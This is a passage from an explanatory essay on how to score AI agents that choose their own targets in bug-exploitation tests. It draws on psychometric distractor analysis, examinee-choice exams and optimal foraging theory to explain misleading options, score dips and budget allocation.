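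The evidence from language models is mixed. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found the decoy effect in several GPT models. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they chose among job candidates, though an initial experiment with GPT-4 did not find it for one occupation. In Jev, adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability away from the wrong answer, the opposite of a decoy effect. But those labels only resembled the wrong answer and were not inferior versions of it. All these studies examined single decisions, so the size of any decoy effect in a long agent task is unknown.

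Testers can also change an agent's choices without adding or removing options. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), adding heavy praise to a tool's description raised its share of choices by 43 to 44 points in two small models. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that the order of products in a shop strongly affected the choices of some older models, in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product listed by 90 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku penalised it by 35. If rewording a bug report moved 43% of the weak agent's trials from A to B, the agent's score would rise from 0.046 to 0.123 with the same three bugs to choose from.

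### Several attempts under one budget

Agents in many tests can abandon one option and try another. The success rate on an option then depends on how much of the budget the agent gives it, so s becomes s(t), where t is the effort spent. If the trial ends at the first success, an agent that tries two options in turn scores

S = s₁(t₁) + (1 − s₁(t₁)) × s₂(t₂)

where t₁ and t₂ together can't exceed the budget. The second term is the chance that the first attempt fails and the second succeeds. Further attempts add further terms of the same kind. In a test that counts every success, as when an agent collects flags from many services, the score is simply the sum of the success rates.

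Suppose the weak agent has 100 actions, and its chance of success on a target grows in proportion to the actions it spends there, reaching 0.02 with all 100 on A or 0.20 with all 100 on B. If it spends them all on B, it scores 0.20. If it spends 80 on A and then 20 on B, its chances are 0.016 and 0.04, for a score of 0.055. If it switches to B after only 10 actions on A, it scores 0.182.

Most of the harm from A therefore appears in the results for B. A tester who looked only at B would see a success rate of 4% after a long detour and 18% after a short one, and might mistake this for a difference in skill at exploiting B. The distortion is larger when an option needs a minimum amount of work before it can succeed. If B required 40 actions of preparation, the agent that arrived with 20 left could not succeed.

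Removing A therefore raises the score if the agent would have scored more by spending its time on the later options than it did by spending that time on A. A distractor takes time only from the options that come after it, so an agent that tries A last loses nothing by trying it, even if it almost never succeeds there.

This calculation assumes that a failed attempt only reduces the remaining budget. In practice, an agent may learn something on A that helps with B, in which case starting with A lowers its score less. But even without such learning, p and s no longer determine the score. Both versions of the weak agent start with A every time and have the same chance of success for any given effort, yet one scores more than three times as much as the other because it stops working on A sooner.

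## What the analysis of wrong answers in multiple-choice tests contributes

How often an agent chooses each option is likely to change as it becomes more capable. Educational testing has established methods for measuring such changes, because test writers need to know which students pick each wrong answer. Applying these methods to the options that agents commit to can identify those that attract models unable to finish them.

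### Counting who picks each wrong answer

The simplest statistic is the share of examinees who pick each distractor. Forthmann, Förster and colleagues (2020), in *How Much g Is in the Distractor?*, describe a common rule of thumb that a distractor needs revision if fewer than 5% of examinees pick it.

The rule's result depends heavily on how hard the question is. If 90% of examinees answer a five-option question correctly, the four distractors split the other 10%, an average of 2.5% each. In *The optimal number of options for multiple-choice questions on high-stakes tests*, Raymond, Stevens and Deniz tried a difficulty-adjusted index on 840 questions from professional credentialing exams. By the traditional definition, most questions had only one or two working distractors. By the new index, 47.3% had three or four.

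*Distractor functioning in modified items* (Rodriguez, 2014) summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 27 articles, which found that cutting multiple-choice questions from five or four options to three had little or no effect, on average, on their difficulty or on the reliability of scores. Testers of agents can't count on the number of options having so little effect. On a menu of 50 bugs, even an agent that chose at random would give each bug only 2% of its trials, and a bug that an agent neglects may be the one on which it would do best.

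A second statistic is the correlation between picking a distractor and the total score on the test. For a distractor D, the formula is

r = (M_D − M) / S × √(P_D / (1 − P_D))

Here M_D is the average score of the examinees who picked D, M is the average score of all examinees, S is the standard deviation of all scores, and P_D is the share who picked D. Suppose M is 20, S is 5, and a fifth of examinees pick D, with an average score of 15. Then r = −1 × √(0.2/0.8) = −0.5. Haladyna and Downing (1988), in *Functional Distractors*, call a distractor functional if it is plausible and has a negative relationship of this kind, meaning that weaker examinees pick it more often.

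A positive correlation between choosing a wrong answer and total score can suggest a faulty question, but Forthmann and colleagues point out that it can also arise when the question is simply hard. Suppose 10% of examinees answer correctly and have an average score of 30, 30% pick D and average 23, and the remaining 60% average about 17. With the same overall mean and standard deviation, r for D is +0.39, even though those who picked D scored well below those who answered correctly. D attracts the second tier of examinees, and a bug that looks promising but is difficult to exploit could attract the second tier of agents in the same way.

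### Trace lines and Bock's model

A single correlation can miss a distractor that middling examinees favour more than weak or strong ones do. Psychometricians therefore also plot the probability of picking each option against ability, as curves called trace lines. They usually measure ability as θ, which comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate examinees' abilities and the properties of questions together. An average examinee has a θ of 0, and one unit is one standard deviation.

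The standard formula for trace lines dates from 1972, when Bock, in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability*, proposed what is now the nominal response model:

P_k = exp(a_kθ + c_k) / [exp(a₁θ + c₁) + … + exp(a_nθ + c_n)]

P_k is the probability that an examinee of ability θ picks option k of n, and exp(x) means e raised to the power x. The number c_k sets how attractive the option is to an average examinee, and a_k sets how its attractiveness changes with ability. Only the differences between options matter, so analysts fix the values for one option and measure the others against it.

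An invented question has a right answer (a = 2, c = 0), a tempting wrong answer (a = 1, c = 1) and a silly one (a = 0, c = 0). For an average examinee, the three terms are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0) = 1, which add up to 4.72. The probability that this examinee chooses the tempting answer is therefore 2.72/4.72, or 58%. The same calculation at two other abilities gives the rest of the table.

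| Ability (θ) | Right answer | Tempting answer | Silly answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% | 1% |

Examinees of middling ability choose the tempting wrong answer most often, because weaker examinees don't know enough to find it plausible and stronger ones can tell it is wrong.

At any given ability θ, Bock's formula is Luce's choice rule with exp(a_kθ + c_k) as the strength of option k. It also makes the strengths depend on ability, and it has the same problem with near-duplicate options as Luce's rule.

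Bock fitted the model to answers to 20 vocabulary questions. Taking into account which wrong answer examinees chose, not only that it was wrong, made ability estimates substantially more precise for those below the median and made little difference above it. This is encouraging for tests of agents, because a weak agent may fail nearly every trial, and its choices are then most of the available evidence.

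Popularity alone doesn't show which wrong answers attract abler examinees. Smith, Louis and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory*, analysed 12,388 sets of answers to a physics test. They modelled whether students answered correctly, then used Bock's formula to rank the wrong answers by how strongly each was associated with higher ability. On one question, 52% of students chose the same wrong answer, but only 3% chose the wrong answer most closely associated with high ability.

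### When middling students do worse than weak ones

As people learn, they can become less likely to answer a question correctly because a wrong answer attracts them. Sadler (1998), in *Psychometric Models of Student Conceptions in Science*, studied this with a 47-question astronomy test whose distractors came from interviews with students and from research on children's ideas. Of the 2,562 sets of answers, 62 came from Harvard students and astronomy professors, and the rest came from 1,250 American students in grades 8 to 12 who took the test at the start and end of a course.

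One question asked what causes night and day, and the right answer was that the earth spins on its axis. The fitted probability of choosing it was 0.63 for students two standard deviations below average, fell to 0.46 for students of moderate ability, and then rose to 1.00 for the most able students. Over the same range, the wrong answer that the earth moves around the sun became more common and then less common.

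The question about the seasons had two tempting wrong answers. Only 12% of the school students correctly said that summer is hotter because the sun is higher in the sky, fewer than the 20% expected from random guessing. Students with an ability of −0.1 were the most likely to answer that the earth's distance from the sun changes. Those with an ability of 1.2 were the most likely to answer that the northern hemisphere's distance changes, which at least allows the two hemispheres to have opposite seasons. Students needed an ability of 1.7 to have an even chance of choosing the right answer.

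On 45 of the 47 questions, the trace line for the right answer was J-shaped, dipping before it rose. Sadler argues that misconceptions are steps towards understanding. For example, a student who has begun to think about what causes the seasons may first settle on the Earth's distance from the Sun, a mistaken theory that a student who has never thought about the seasons would not hold.

Bock's formula as given above can't produce this dip in an option that has the largest a. The odds between that option and any other, exp((a_k − a_j)θ + c_k − c_j), rise with ability, so its probability must rise too. Sadler used an extended version with a hidden group of examinees who don't know and guess:

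P_k = [exp(z_k) + d_k exp(z₀)] / [exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_n)]

Each z stands for aθ + c, z₀ belongs to the hidden group, and d_k is the share of guessers who choose option k. The model now allows weak students to be right without understanding the question, and to lose that advantage when they adopt a misconception. Guesses need not be spread evenly across the options. The weak students answered the night-and-day question correctly 63% of the time, far better than chance with five options, perhaps because some were repeating a sentence they had heard.

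The evidence for the dip is stronger on the seasons question than on the night and day question. Sadler's estimates of ability are precise only between −0.9 and 2.5. If abilities followed a normal curve, only about 60 of the 2,562 sets of answers would lie below −2, so the 0.63 on night and day depends on few students and a fitted curve. On the seasons question, students became less likely to choose the right answer as ability rose to 0.4, which is well inside the precise range. Sadler also compared different students instead of following the same ones for years, and says that only a longitudinal study could confirm that individuals pass through these stages.

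### How an agent's score could dip

Agents' scores can dip as their skill increases for a related reason. Suppose that recognising a promising bug takes less skill than exploiting it. A very weak agent overlooks the bug and works on ordinary ones, sometimes with success. A somewhat better agent recognises the promising bug and commits to it, but fails because only a much better agent can exploit it.

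The next table shows five agents in order of capability. All its numbers are invented.

| Capability level | Share of trials on the promising bug | Success on that bug | Success on ordinary bugs | Score with all bugs | Score without the promising bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 12% | 10.8% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% | 16% | 8.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 90% | 3% | 20% | 4.7% | 20% |
| 4 | 95% | 45% | 24% | 44.0% | 24% |
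| 5 | 95% | 90% | 28% | 86.9% | 28% |

Each agent is better than the one before it at every kind of bug, yet the score falls by more than half between levels 1 and 3. A developer who compared those two agents on this test alone would conclude that the newer one was worse. The developer also couldn't predict the jump after level 3 from the low score there.

To see where the fall comes from, write p for the share of trials on the promising bug, h for success on it and e for success on the ordinary bugs, so that the score is ph + (1 − p)e. The change in score from one level to the next is then

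Δp × (h − e) + p × Δh + (1 − p) × Δe

where Δ marks a change and the other quantities are averages over the two levels. The first term is the effect of choosing differently, and the other two are the effect of greater skill. From level 2 to level 3, the first term is 0.4 × (0.02 − 0.18), a loss of 6.4 points. Greater skill returns 2.6 points, which leaves a net fall of 3.8. A dip therefore needs choices to move towards the promising bug while the ordinary ones still pay better, and to move fast enough to outweigh the improvement in skill.

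Guessing by the weakest students makes the dip possible in Sadler's questions. An agent's score can dip without any guessing, because choosing a bug earns nothing until the agent exploits it. But an agent that could judge its own chances would avoid the dip. At level 3, it would see that the bug was promising but that it had only a 3% chance of finishing the exploit, and it would work on something else. The dip therefore depends on agents learning to recognise good bugs before they learn which ones are too hard for them to exploit.

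Anthropic's published Firefox scores rise with each stronger model, although Sonnet 4.6 scored higher once two bugs were removed, as the agents at levels 2 and 3 do here. Models weaker than Sonnet 4.6 would have to be tested to find out whether scores fall at any point as capability increases.

### A logging procedure for agent tests

Testers can look for such bugs in transcripts they already have. Before seeing the results, they should choose a rule for deciding which option a run committed to. A simple rule is to take the option on which the run spent the most tokens, and to label the run "uncommitted" if no option received at least, say, half of the tokens. Recording the tokens spent on every option takes little extra work and lets testers apply a different rule later. Either a person or a program can apply the rule, with a second reader checking a sample.

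The tester then counts runs and successes for each model and option. The invented log below covers four models with 50 runs each, and the tester suspects bug A.

| Model, weakest first | Runs on A | Successes on A | Runs on other bugs | Successes on other bugs | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 6 | 12% |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 10% |
| 3 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 6% |
| 4 | 45 | 30 | 5 | 1 | 62% |

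The trace line for A, which plots the share of runs on A against capability, rises from 20% to 90%. The success rate on A is near zero for the first three models and two thirds for the fourth. An option should be flagged when more capable models choose it more often but some of them succeed on it less often than on the alternatives. Bug A meets this criterion for models 2 and 3, but for model 4 it appears to be the best choice available.

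The measure of capability should come from a test other than A, because otherwise success on A helps determine a model's position on both axes. Psychometricians take a similar precaution when they compare performance on one question with the total score on all the others. An outside measure also fixes which direction counts as more capable. Smith and colleagues found that the plain version of Bock's model sometimes reversed this direction on their data, linking the right answer to low ability.

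Shuffling the options between runs is another easy safeguard. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) extends Bock's model to language models answering multiple-choice questions and includes a separate term for a language model's preference for particular positions in the list. Without that term or shuffling, an option that always came first could seem more attractive than it is.

A flag is only a reason to investigate further. Model 3 succeeded in 2 of its 10 runs on other bugs, so the usual 95% interval for its true success rate is about 3% to 56%. The more strongly a distractor attracts an agent, the fewer runs show what the agent could have done instead. Those runs may also be unusual ones in which the agent happened to spot a way into another bug. Assigning model 3 to the other bugs for another 50 runs would provide much better evidence.

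### Where agents differ from examinees

A multiple-choice test has one answer key for everyone, but the best bug depends on the model, so an option can be flagged only for a particular model. A test writer can rewrite or remove a misleading distractor, but removing bug A would take away nearly all of model 4's successes. Sadler complains that makers of standardised tests discard questions with tempting misconceptions because the trace lines look wrong, and so lose their best evidence of how students think. Deleting a bug because it produces odd scores could lose similar evidence about the models.

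An agent can also change its choice over time. An examinee marks one answer, whereas an agent can try A for ten minutes, work on B for an hour and return to A. If two agents both spend most of their tokens on A, a single label doesn't show that one gave up on it early and the other late. It also doesn't show what the agent knew when it chose. An agent may start on A because A looks easy and stay because it has found something useful, and a reader needs the transcript to tell this from stubbornness.

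Using a trace line also assumes that one number captures ability. Sadler checked this and found that a single factor dominated the students' answers. In agents, finding a promising bug and exploiting it may well be separate skills, in which case two models with the same general score could choose very differently. If separate measures of the two skills exist, the shares are worth plotting against each.

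The hardest problem is getting enough examinees. In *Using distractor-driven standards-based multiple-choice assessments and Rasch modeling*, Herrmann-Abell and DeBoer had 13,360 students for a chemistry test similar in design to Sadler's. Smith and colleagues cite a rule that a model needs at least ten sets of answers for each number it estimates, and they had 722 numbers to estimate. For a menu of 50 bugs, Bock's formula has 98 numbers to estimate, two for each bug except the reference bug, so the rule would require at least 980 choices.

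Running four models 250 times each would produce 1,000 choices but cover only four levels of ability. More runs give a more accurate estimate of how often a model makes each choice, but they don't add points to the curve. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* gets similar detail from the full set of probabilities that each language model assigns to the possible answers. Models from one company may also have similar tendencies, so ten of them can provide less information than ten unrelated students.

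Even simpler statistical models are unreliable with so few examinees. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reports Jiang and colleagues' warning that estimates of question properties are poor with 30 test takers. They advise researchers to simulate data from their fitted model and check whether they can recover the parameter values they put in. The same paper cites a finding that one model's score on a coding benchmark can vary by up to 30 percentage points with the scaffold, or harness. If a tester pools runs from different harnesses to get more data, the resulting plot may therefore reflect differences between the harnesses.

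Researchers fit item response models to agents when the tester assigns the tasks. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits one with a single difficulty for each of 250 security tasks. Every agent attempted every task four times, so the model could place agents and tasks on one scale. It gave the strongest agent a less than even chance of success on 66 tasks, with an interval of 48 to 78. In a free-choice test, most combinations of agent and option have few runs or none, and the gaps are not random because the agents' choices create them. With a dozen AI models, it is safer to plot the raw shares and the number of runs behind each than a fitted curve.

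## What happened when examinees could pick their own questions

Exams that ask students to answer one question out of several leave the same kind of gaps, because testers don't see how a student would have done on the other questions. Wainer and Thissen reviewed the history and effects of such exams in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing* (1994). They concluded that choice doesn't achieve its aim of drawing out each student's best performance, and that a test can't fairly offer it unless testers can correct for differences in the questions' difficulty.

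Patterson (2013), in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, traces the practice of letting examinees choose questions back to an Oxford examination of 1858, whose organisers wanted to give candidates a wide selection and "the least occasion for subsequent complaint". More recently, students taking an Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry exam, which American high schoolers sit after a college-level course, answered three questions out of five. There are ten ways to choose three questions from five, so the students were in effect taking ten different exams. Cambridge Assessment's *Spoilt for choice?* calls these "virtual exams". English exam boards can lower the grade boundary for a paper that turns out to be hard, but they usually don't adjust for a hard virtual exam within a paper.

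### Why the marks are hard to compare

Suppose 200 students take an exam with a compulsory section, followed by a choice between questions A and B. Half choose A and average 60 marks on it, and half choose B and average 50. Both groups do equally well on the compulsory section. The tester has to decide whether to add marks for the students who chose B, a correction psychometricians call equating.

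The right correction depends on how each group would have done on the question it skipped. The table gives three invented possibilities, all consistent with the marks the tester has.

| What might be true | A-choosers on A (known) | A-choosers on B (unknown) | B-choosers on A (unknown) | B-choosers on B (known) | Everyone on A | Everyone on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is harder for everyone | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
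| Each group chose its better question | 60 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| A is harder, and its choosers chose badly | 60 | 80 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 65 |

In the first case, the students who took B deserve 10 extra marks. In the second, nobody deserves any because the questions are equally hard overall. In the third, the students who took A deserve the extra marks.

Statisticians classify missing data by what caused it to be missing. If students tossed a coin to choose, the skipped answers would be missing completely at random. If the choice depended only on something the tester had recorded, such as the compulsory score, they would be missing at random. They are missing not at random if the choice depends on something unrecorded that also affects the result, such as how well the student would have done on each question. Write X for the compulsory score, and Y_A and Y_B for the marks a student would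 get on A and B. The skipped answers are missing at random if

P(chooses A | X, Y_A, Y_B) = P(chooses A | X)

and missing not at random if the chance of choosing A still depends on Y_A or Y_B among students with the same X. That is likely whenever students know something about their own strengths.

The usual adjustment assumes that the skipped answers are missing at random. It treats students with equal compulsory scores as interchangeable, so it assigns the A-choosers the B-choosers' mark of 50 on B, and the B-choosers the A-choosers' mark of 60 on A. This gives the first row of the table. The exam data can't show whether the assumption is right, because the known marks are the same in all three rows. Allen, Holland and Thayer (1993), in *The Optional Essay Problem and the Hypothesis of Equal Difficulty AP*, argue that every method of adjusting optional essay scores must assume something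 about the unobserved answers.

More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem. Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, showed that when students choose their questions, standard item response models generally don't give valid results unless, among students with the same recorded answers, the choice is unrelated to ability and to how they would have answered the questions they skipped. The exceptions require extraordinary circumstances.

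Patterson describes a simulation in which Bradlow and Thomas broke this condition. When the simulated students chose at random between an easier and a harder question, the difficulty estimates had almost no bias. In another version, above-average students chose the easier question 95% of the time, and below-average students chose the harder one just as often. This made easy questions look easier than they were and hard questions look harder.

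Patterson doubts that weak students would so consistently prefer the harder question, and thinks they more likely couldn't tell which was easier. Patterson therefore simulated a milder pattern, in which above-average students always chose the easier of two essays and the others chose at random. Even with 5,000 examinees in each of 30 simulated datasets, the model had serious trouble estimating the properties of the questions and graders. However, Patterson made the two essays differ greatly in difficulty to create a worst case.

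### When students chose and then answered everything

Researchers can find out how students would do on the questions they didn't choose by asking which question they prefer and then making them answer all of them. Wang, Wainer and Thissen (1993) did this in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams* with 213 high school students who took the AP chemistry exam. According to Patterson, the students answered 20 multiple-choice questions and marked their preferred question in each of three pairs. In one pair, some students preferred question 12 even though it was much harder than question 11, and they did better on question 11 than on question 12.

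Wang concluded that a fair test with choice is "only possible when it is unnecessary". Testers can correct the marks for difficulty and make them comparable only if they can predict how students would have done on the questions they skipped. But once the marks are corrected, students gain nothing by picking the easier question.

Students chose better in a similar experiment with history essays. In *Choice Among Essay Topics*, Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996) had students choose between two topics but write on both. Scores were about a third of a standard deviation higher on the preferred topic. But 32% of the students in US history and 29% in European history scored higher on the other topic. Patterson reports that the share of students who scored best on the topic they preferred ranged from 61% to 92%, depending on the topic.

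The 32% probably overstates how many students chose badly, because a mark on a single essay is partly luck. Suppose every student could expect to score a third of a standard deviation higher on the preferred topic, and the marks on the two essays had a correlation of 0.5. The difference between a student's two marks would then have a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = 1. If the differences were normally distributed, about 37% of students would score lower on their preferred topic, even though all of them had chosen correctly. The correlation is invented, but the calculation shows that we can't work out from the experiment how many students misjudged their strengths.

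In *Giving a Choice of Topics on a Test of Basic Writing Skills* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992), undergraduates said how much they liked each of 20 topics, and each then wrote at least two 50-minute essays. Their preferences differed widely but had little if any relation to their scores. One likely reason the result differed from that of the history essays is that students need to know some history to write about it, while a general writing topic requires little special knowledge.

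Even for history, the results were inconsistent. Allen, Holland and Thayer (2005) reanalysed the data from the history experiment in *Measuring the Benefits of Examinee-Selected Questions*. Patterson reports that students who preferred a topic scored significantly higher on it in five of eight samples, and that there was no significant relationship in the other three. Patterson treats this as a reason to question the assumption that skipped answers are missing at random, but not as proof against it.

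### Who lost by choosing

Choice most clearly hurt the students who preferred the harder chemistry question. The evidence on demographic groups is weaker. In a Georgia writing test that Patterson describes, the gap between Black and White students was 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations smaller when students could choose their topic, while the gap between girls and boys was about the same. *Effects of Examinee Choice on a Test of Divergent Thinking* (Powers and Bennett, 1998) found that questions appealed differently to groups defined by gender, ethnicity, college major and ability, but its results on how choice affected each group's performance were generally inconclusive.

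Choosing a popular question is not a reliable way to score well. Wang (1999), in a study of 618 students in Hawaii, notes that test-takers often score lower on the questions that more of them choose. Popular questions aren't necessarily harder, though. Patterson cites a study of younger children in which those who chose the easiest questions tended to have below-average scores on the whole test, so a popular question may have a low average because weaker students choose it. Patterson also cites a suggestion that graders become harsher after reading many essays on the same topic. A program that checks whether an exploit works doesn't become harsher, but the average success rate on a popular bug still depends on which agents choose it.

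### The case for letting examinees choose

Supporters of choice argue that compulsory questions can be unfair too. A history teacher may spend months on one period and barely mention another. If an exam is meant to measure general skill in history, a compulsory question on the neglected period partly measures what the teacher chose to cover. Letting students skip that question could make the marks more accurate.

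The experiment with history essays gives this argument some support. Bridgeman and colleagues compared the essay marks with a separate measure of proficiency in history. In US history, the correlation with that measure was 0.40 for essays on the preferred topic and 0.34 for essays on the other one. In European history, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.44. On both exams, the preferred essay was a modestly better indicator of what the student knew.

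Powers and Bennett also tested choice, using an experimental section of the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Some students were assigned particular questions, while others could choose. Students who chose a question scored higher on it than students who were assigned it. Patterson puts the difference at 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But in the Georgia test, students with a choice of two topics scored no better than students without one.

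Another defence is that choosing well is itself worth testing. Thissen and Wainer (1992) argue in *Choosing* that a record of which questions students chose, without any of their answers, may measure proficiency as reliably as the graded test. In *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests*, Culpepper and Balamuta (2015) had people answer two questions and choose one of them. The design and payment scheme encouraged choices that matched people's ability, and these choices carried about as much information about ability as the answers did.

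If the choice is part of what the exam measures, every student has taken the same exam and the marks need no equating. But examiners can no longer tell from a low mark whether the student chose badly or answered badly. Exams for some jobs also can't offer a choice. Patterson gives the example of a medical licensing exam, where candidates should have to show that they can both stitch a wound and draw blood.

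Cambridge Assessment recommends avoiding optional questions unless there is a good reason to use them, and making any that are used as similar as possible. Following the second recommendation would defeat the purpose of a test of triage, because it wouldn't matter which bug an agent chose if they were all equally difficult and required the same skills.

### What changes when the examinee is an AI model

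Wainer and Thissen wrote that a test with choice needs data from an unselected sample of fully motivated examinees, who answer a question whether or not they would have picked it. This is hard to arrange with students, who get tired after writing one essay, may put less effort into a topic they dislike, and can't write the same essay a hundred times as if for the first time.

An AI model can start every trial afresh, so if it picked bug A in most of its runs, a tester can then assign it the bugs it passed over and count how often it succeeds. Repeated trials also deal with luck, which was a problem in the history experiment, because the tester can compare success rates instead of two single marks.

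The main limit is the number of trials required. A hundred assigned trials on each of 50 bugs would take 5,000 trials, twenty times as many as in one version of Anthropic's Firefox test, and a success rate near 50% would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Finding the average across the menu takes far fewer trials, because the tester can assign bugs at random and pool the results. With 250 trials, the margin would be about 6 points at most. The tester needs that average to calculate the selection gain, but it doesn't show which bugs the agent should have chosen.

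Even with unlimited trials, an agent's success rate on a bug can depend on whether it chose the bug or was assigned it. Suppose an agent's first look at bug A reveals a way in on half of its runs, depending on which file it happens to open. It succeeds on 60% of the runs where it finds a way in and 10% of the others. If the agent is free to choose and commits to A only after finding a way in, its success rate on A is 60%. If the tester assigns it A every time, the rate is 35%. The 60% rate is relevant to someone who lets the agent find its own target, and the 35% rate to someone who tells it what to attack.

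The same difficulty affects the bugs the agent passed over. Assigned trials on B show how often the model succeeds on B in general, but not how it would have done in the runs where it chose A. It may have chosen A in those runs because it had overlooked something useful about B. A tester could get a better estimate by copying a run just before the agent chooses and telling the copy to work on B, though the instruction could change how the agent behaves.

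An agent that is assigned a single bug may also infer that somebody thinks the bug is exploitable, and work on it longer than it otherwise would. It doesn't have to survey the menu either, so it has more of its budget left for the exploit. These effects could explain part of any difference between chosen and assigned results.

Finally, the tester has to keep everything else the same, including the harness. If Anthropic now assigned Sonnet 4.6 the bugs the model had passed over in its first Firefox run, Anthropic would need to use the harness from that run or repeat the free-choice trials on the newer harness.

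## Foraging, satisficing and optimal search as standards for how an agent should spend its budget

Assigned trials show how often an agent succeeds on each bug. To call the agent's choices wasteful, a tester also needs to know how a sensible agent would have divided its budget. Ecologists and economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, for animals looking for food and for people looking for jobs, bargains or new technologies. Four of their models are relevant to agent tests. They address which options to take, when to leave one, when to settle for one that is good enough, and in what order to try options of uncertain value.

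Three of the four models describe a searcher that knows the odds and makes the best use of them. If ignoring an option uses none of the budget, removing that option can't help such a searcher, which could have ignored it anyway. When removing an option raises an agent's score, either the agent has made a mistake or one of the models' assumptions doesn't hold in the test.

### Which options to take

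In 1966, the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka published a model of how an animal should choose its food. Pianka (1988), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that foraging theory did not exist a year earlier. MacArthur and Pianka argued that a predator should pass up poor prey only if it is likely to meet something better in the time it would spend catching and eating the poor one. Diets should therefore be narrow when good food is plentiful and broad when it is scarce. Charnov (1976), in *Optimal foraging*, developed a simple model for animals that meet their prey at random.

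In the standard version, prey of type i yields eᵢ, takes hᵢ hours to catch and eat, and turns up λᵢ times per hour of searching. A forager that takes types 1 to k and ignores the rest earns an hourly rate of

R = (λ₁e₁ + … + λₖeₖ) / (1 + λ₁h₁ + … + λₖhₖ)

The numerator is the yield from an hour of searching. The denominator is that hour plus the time the forager spends handling what it finds. To maximize R, the forager ranks the types by e/h, their yield per hour of handling. It then adds the next type down only if that type's e/h exceeds the R it gets from the better types alone, because a type below that rate would lower the average.

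An agent working through a stream of crash reports faces a similar choice. In an invented example, a promising crash turns up once per hour of reading, takes an hour to develop, and earns 0.5 points on average. A weak crash takes half an hour and earns 0.1 points, or 0.2 per hour. If the agent takes only promising crashes, it earns 0.5/(1 + 1) = 0.25 points per hour, so it should skip the weak ones. Taking every weak crash as well would lower its rate to 0.233 if two turned up per hour of reading, and to 0.208 if twenty did.

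The number of weak crashes doesn't affect the decision, because the test that excludes the weak type doesn't include its λ. This predicts that in agent tests, adding any number of poor options should not change what a well-informed agent pursues, although removing good ones can. If promising crashes turned up half as often, the agent would earn only 0.167 points per hour from them, and the weak ones would become worth taking.

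The prediction depends on the forager recognising each type instantly and without effort, which *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory* (Green, 1989) lists among the model's assumptions. An agent, however, has to read a crash report before it can dismiss it. If an hour of searching turns up twenty weak crashes and each takes three minutes to recognise, the rate from promising crashes alone drops to 0.5/3 = 0.167, and the agent should start taking weak ones. A tester who adds many poor options should therefore check how much of the budget the agent spends reading them before blaming its judgment.

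Animals behave as the model predicts in some respects. Charnov found that a mantid did so, but noted that other explanations were possible. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reviews two decades of tests and cites a count by one of the theory's harshest critics, in which animals preferred the more profitable prey in over 75% of the relevant studies. Results were mixed on whether the abundance of a prey type affects the decision to take it. Animals consistently violated the prediction that they should either always or never take a given type. If a forager's choices vary even a little, the model no longer makes that prediction, so a few trials on a poor option are not evidence that an agent is choosing badly.

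### When to leave an option

Food often comes in patches, such as a bush full of berries, and a forager finds less and less in a patch as it empties it. Charnov's marginal value theorem, also from 1976, gives the best time to leave. If g(t) is the gain after t hours in a patch and τ is the time needed to reach the next one, a forager in a world of identical patches earns g(t)/(t + τ) per hour. That rate is highest when

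g′(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

The left side is the forager's current rate of gain in the patch, and the right side is its average rate of gain, including travel time. The forager should leave when the current rate falls to the average. Leaving earlier or later would lower its average.

For an agent, a patch is one option, and travel is the work of switching, which means ending one approach, reading new files and setting up new tools. Suppose an agent faces a long series of similar options, each with expected points of 0.5(1 − e^(−t)) after t hours, and needs 0.25 hours to switch. The condition for leaving simplifies to e^t = t + 1.25, so the agent should switch after about 0.63 hours on each option.

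| Hours on each option | Expected points per option | Points per hour, including the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 2.00 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3.00 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

The agent should leave with less than half of the available points, which may look like giving up too easily. Small errors in timing lower the rate only slightly, but staying for three hours cuts it by almost half.

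The same rate determines which options the agent should skip. An option with a ceiling of 0.1 and the same shape of curve yields 0.1 points per hour at first and less after that. Since the agent can gain 0.27 points per hour elsewhere, it should spend no time on this option, even though it might succeed. It should spend about 1.1 hours on a rare option with a ceiling of 0.8.

An agent should stay longer with each option when switching takes more time. If a switch took an hour, the agent should spend 1.15 hours on each option and would earn 0.16 points per hour. Agents should therefore persist longer in tests where each target needs a slow build or a long read, and leave sooner when a tester adds other good options. Stephens found this link between travel time and length of stay practically everywhere researchers had looked for it in animals. But when Stephens and Krebs tabulated 125 studies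 of the two foraging models, they found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits, although about 64% of the studies were not designed to test for one.

#### Learning from the option itself

Green objects that the basic theorem fixes the leaving time in advance, while a real forager learns how good a patch is by searching it. In Green's example, where patches vary widely in how much food they hold, a forager that adjusts to what it finds catches 8.07 prey per unit of time, while one that ignores what it finds catches 4.60, about 43% less. Failing to distinguish large patches from small ones lowers the catch rate by only about 1%. Like the forager that ignores what it finds, an agent could lose points if its harness gives it the same number of minutes on every bug.

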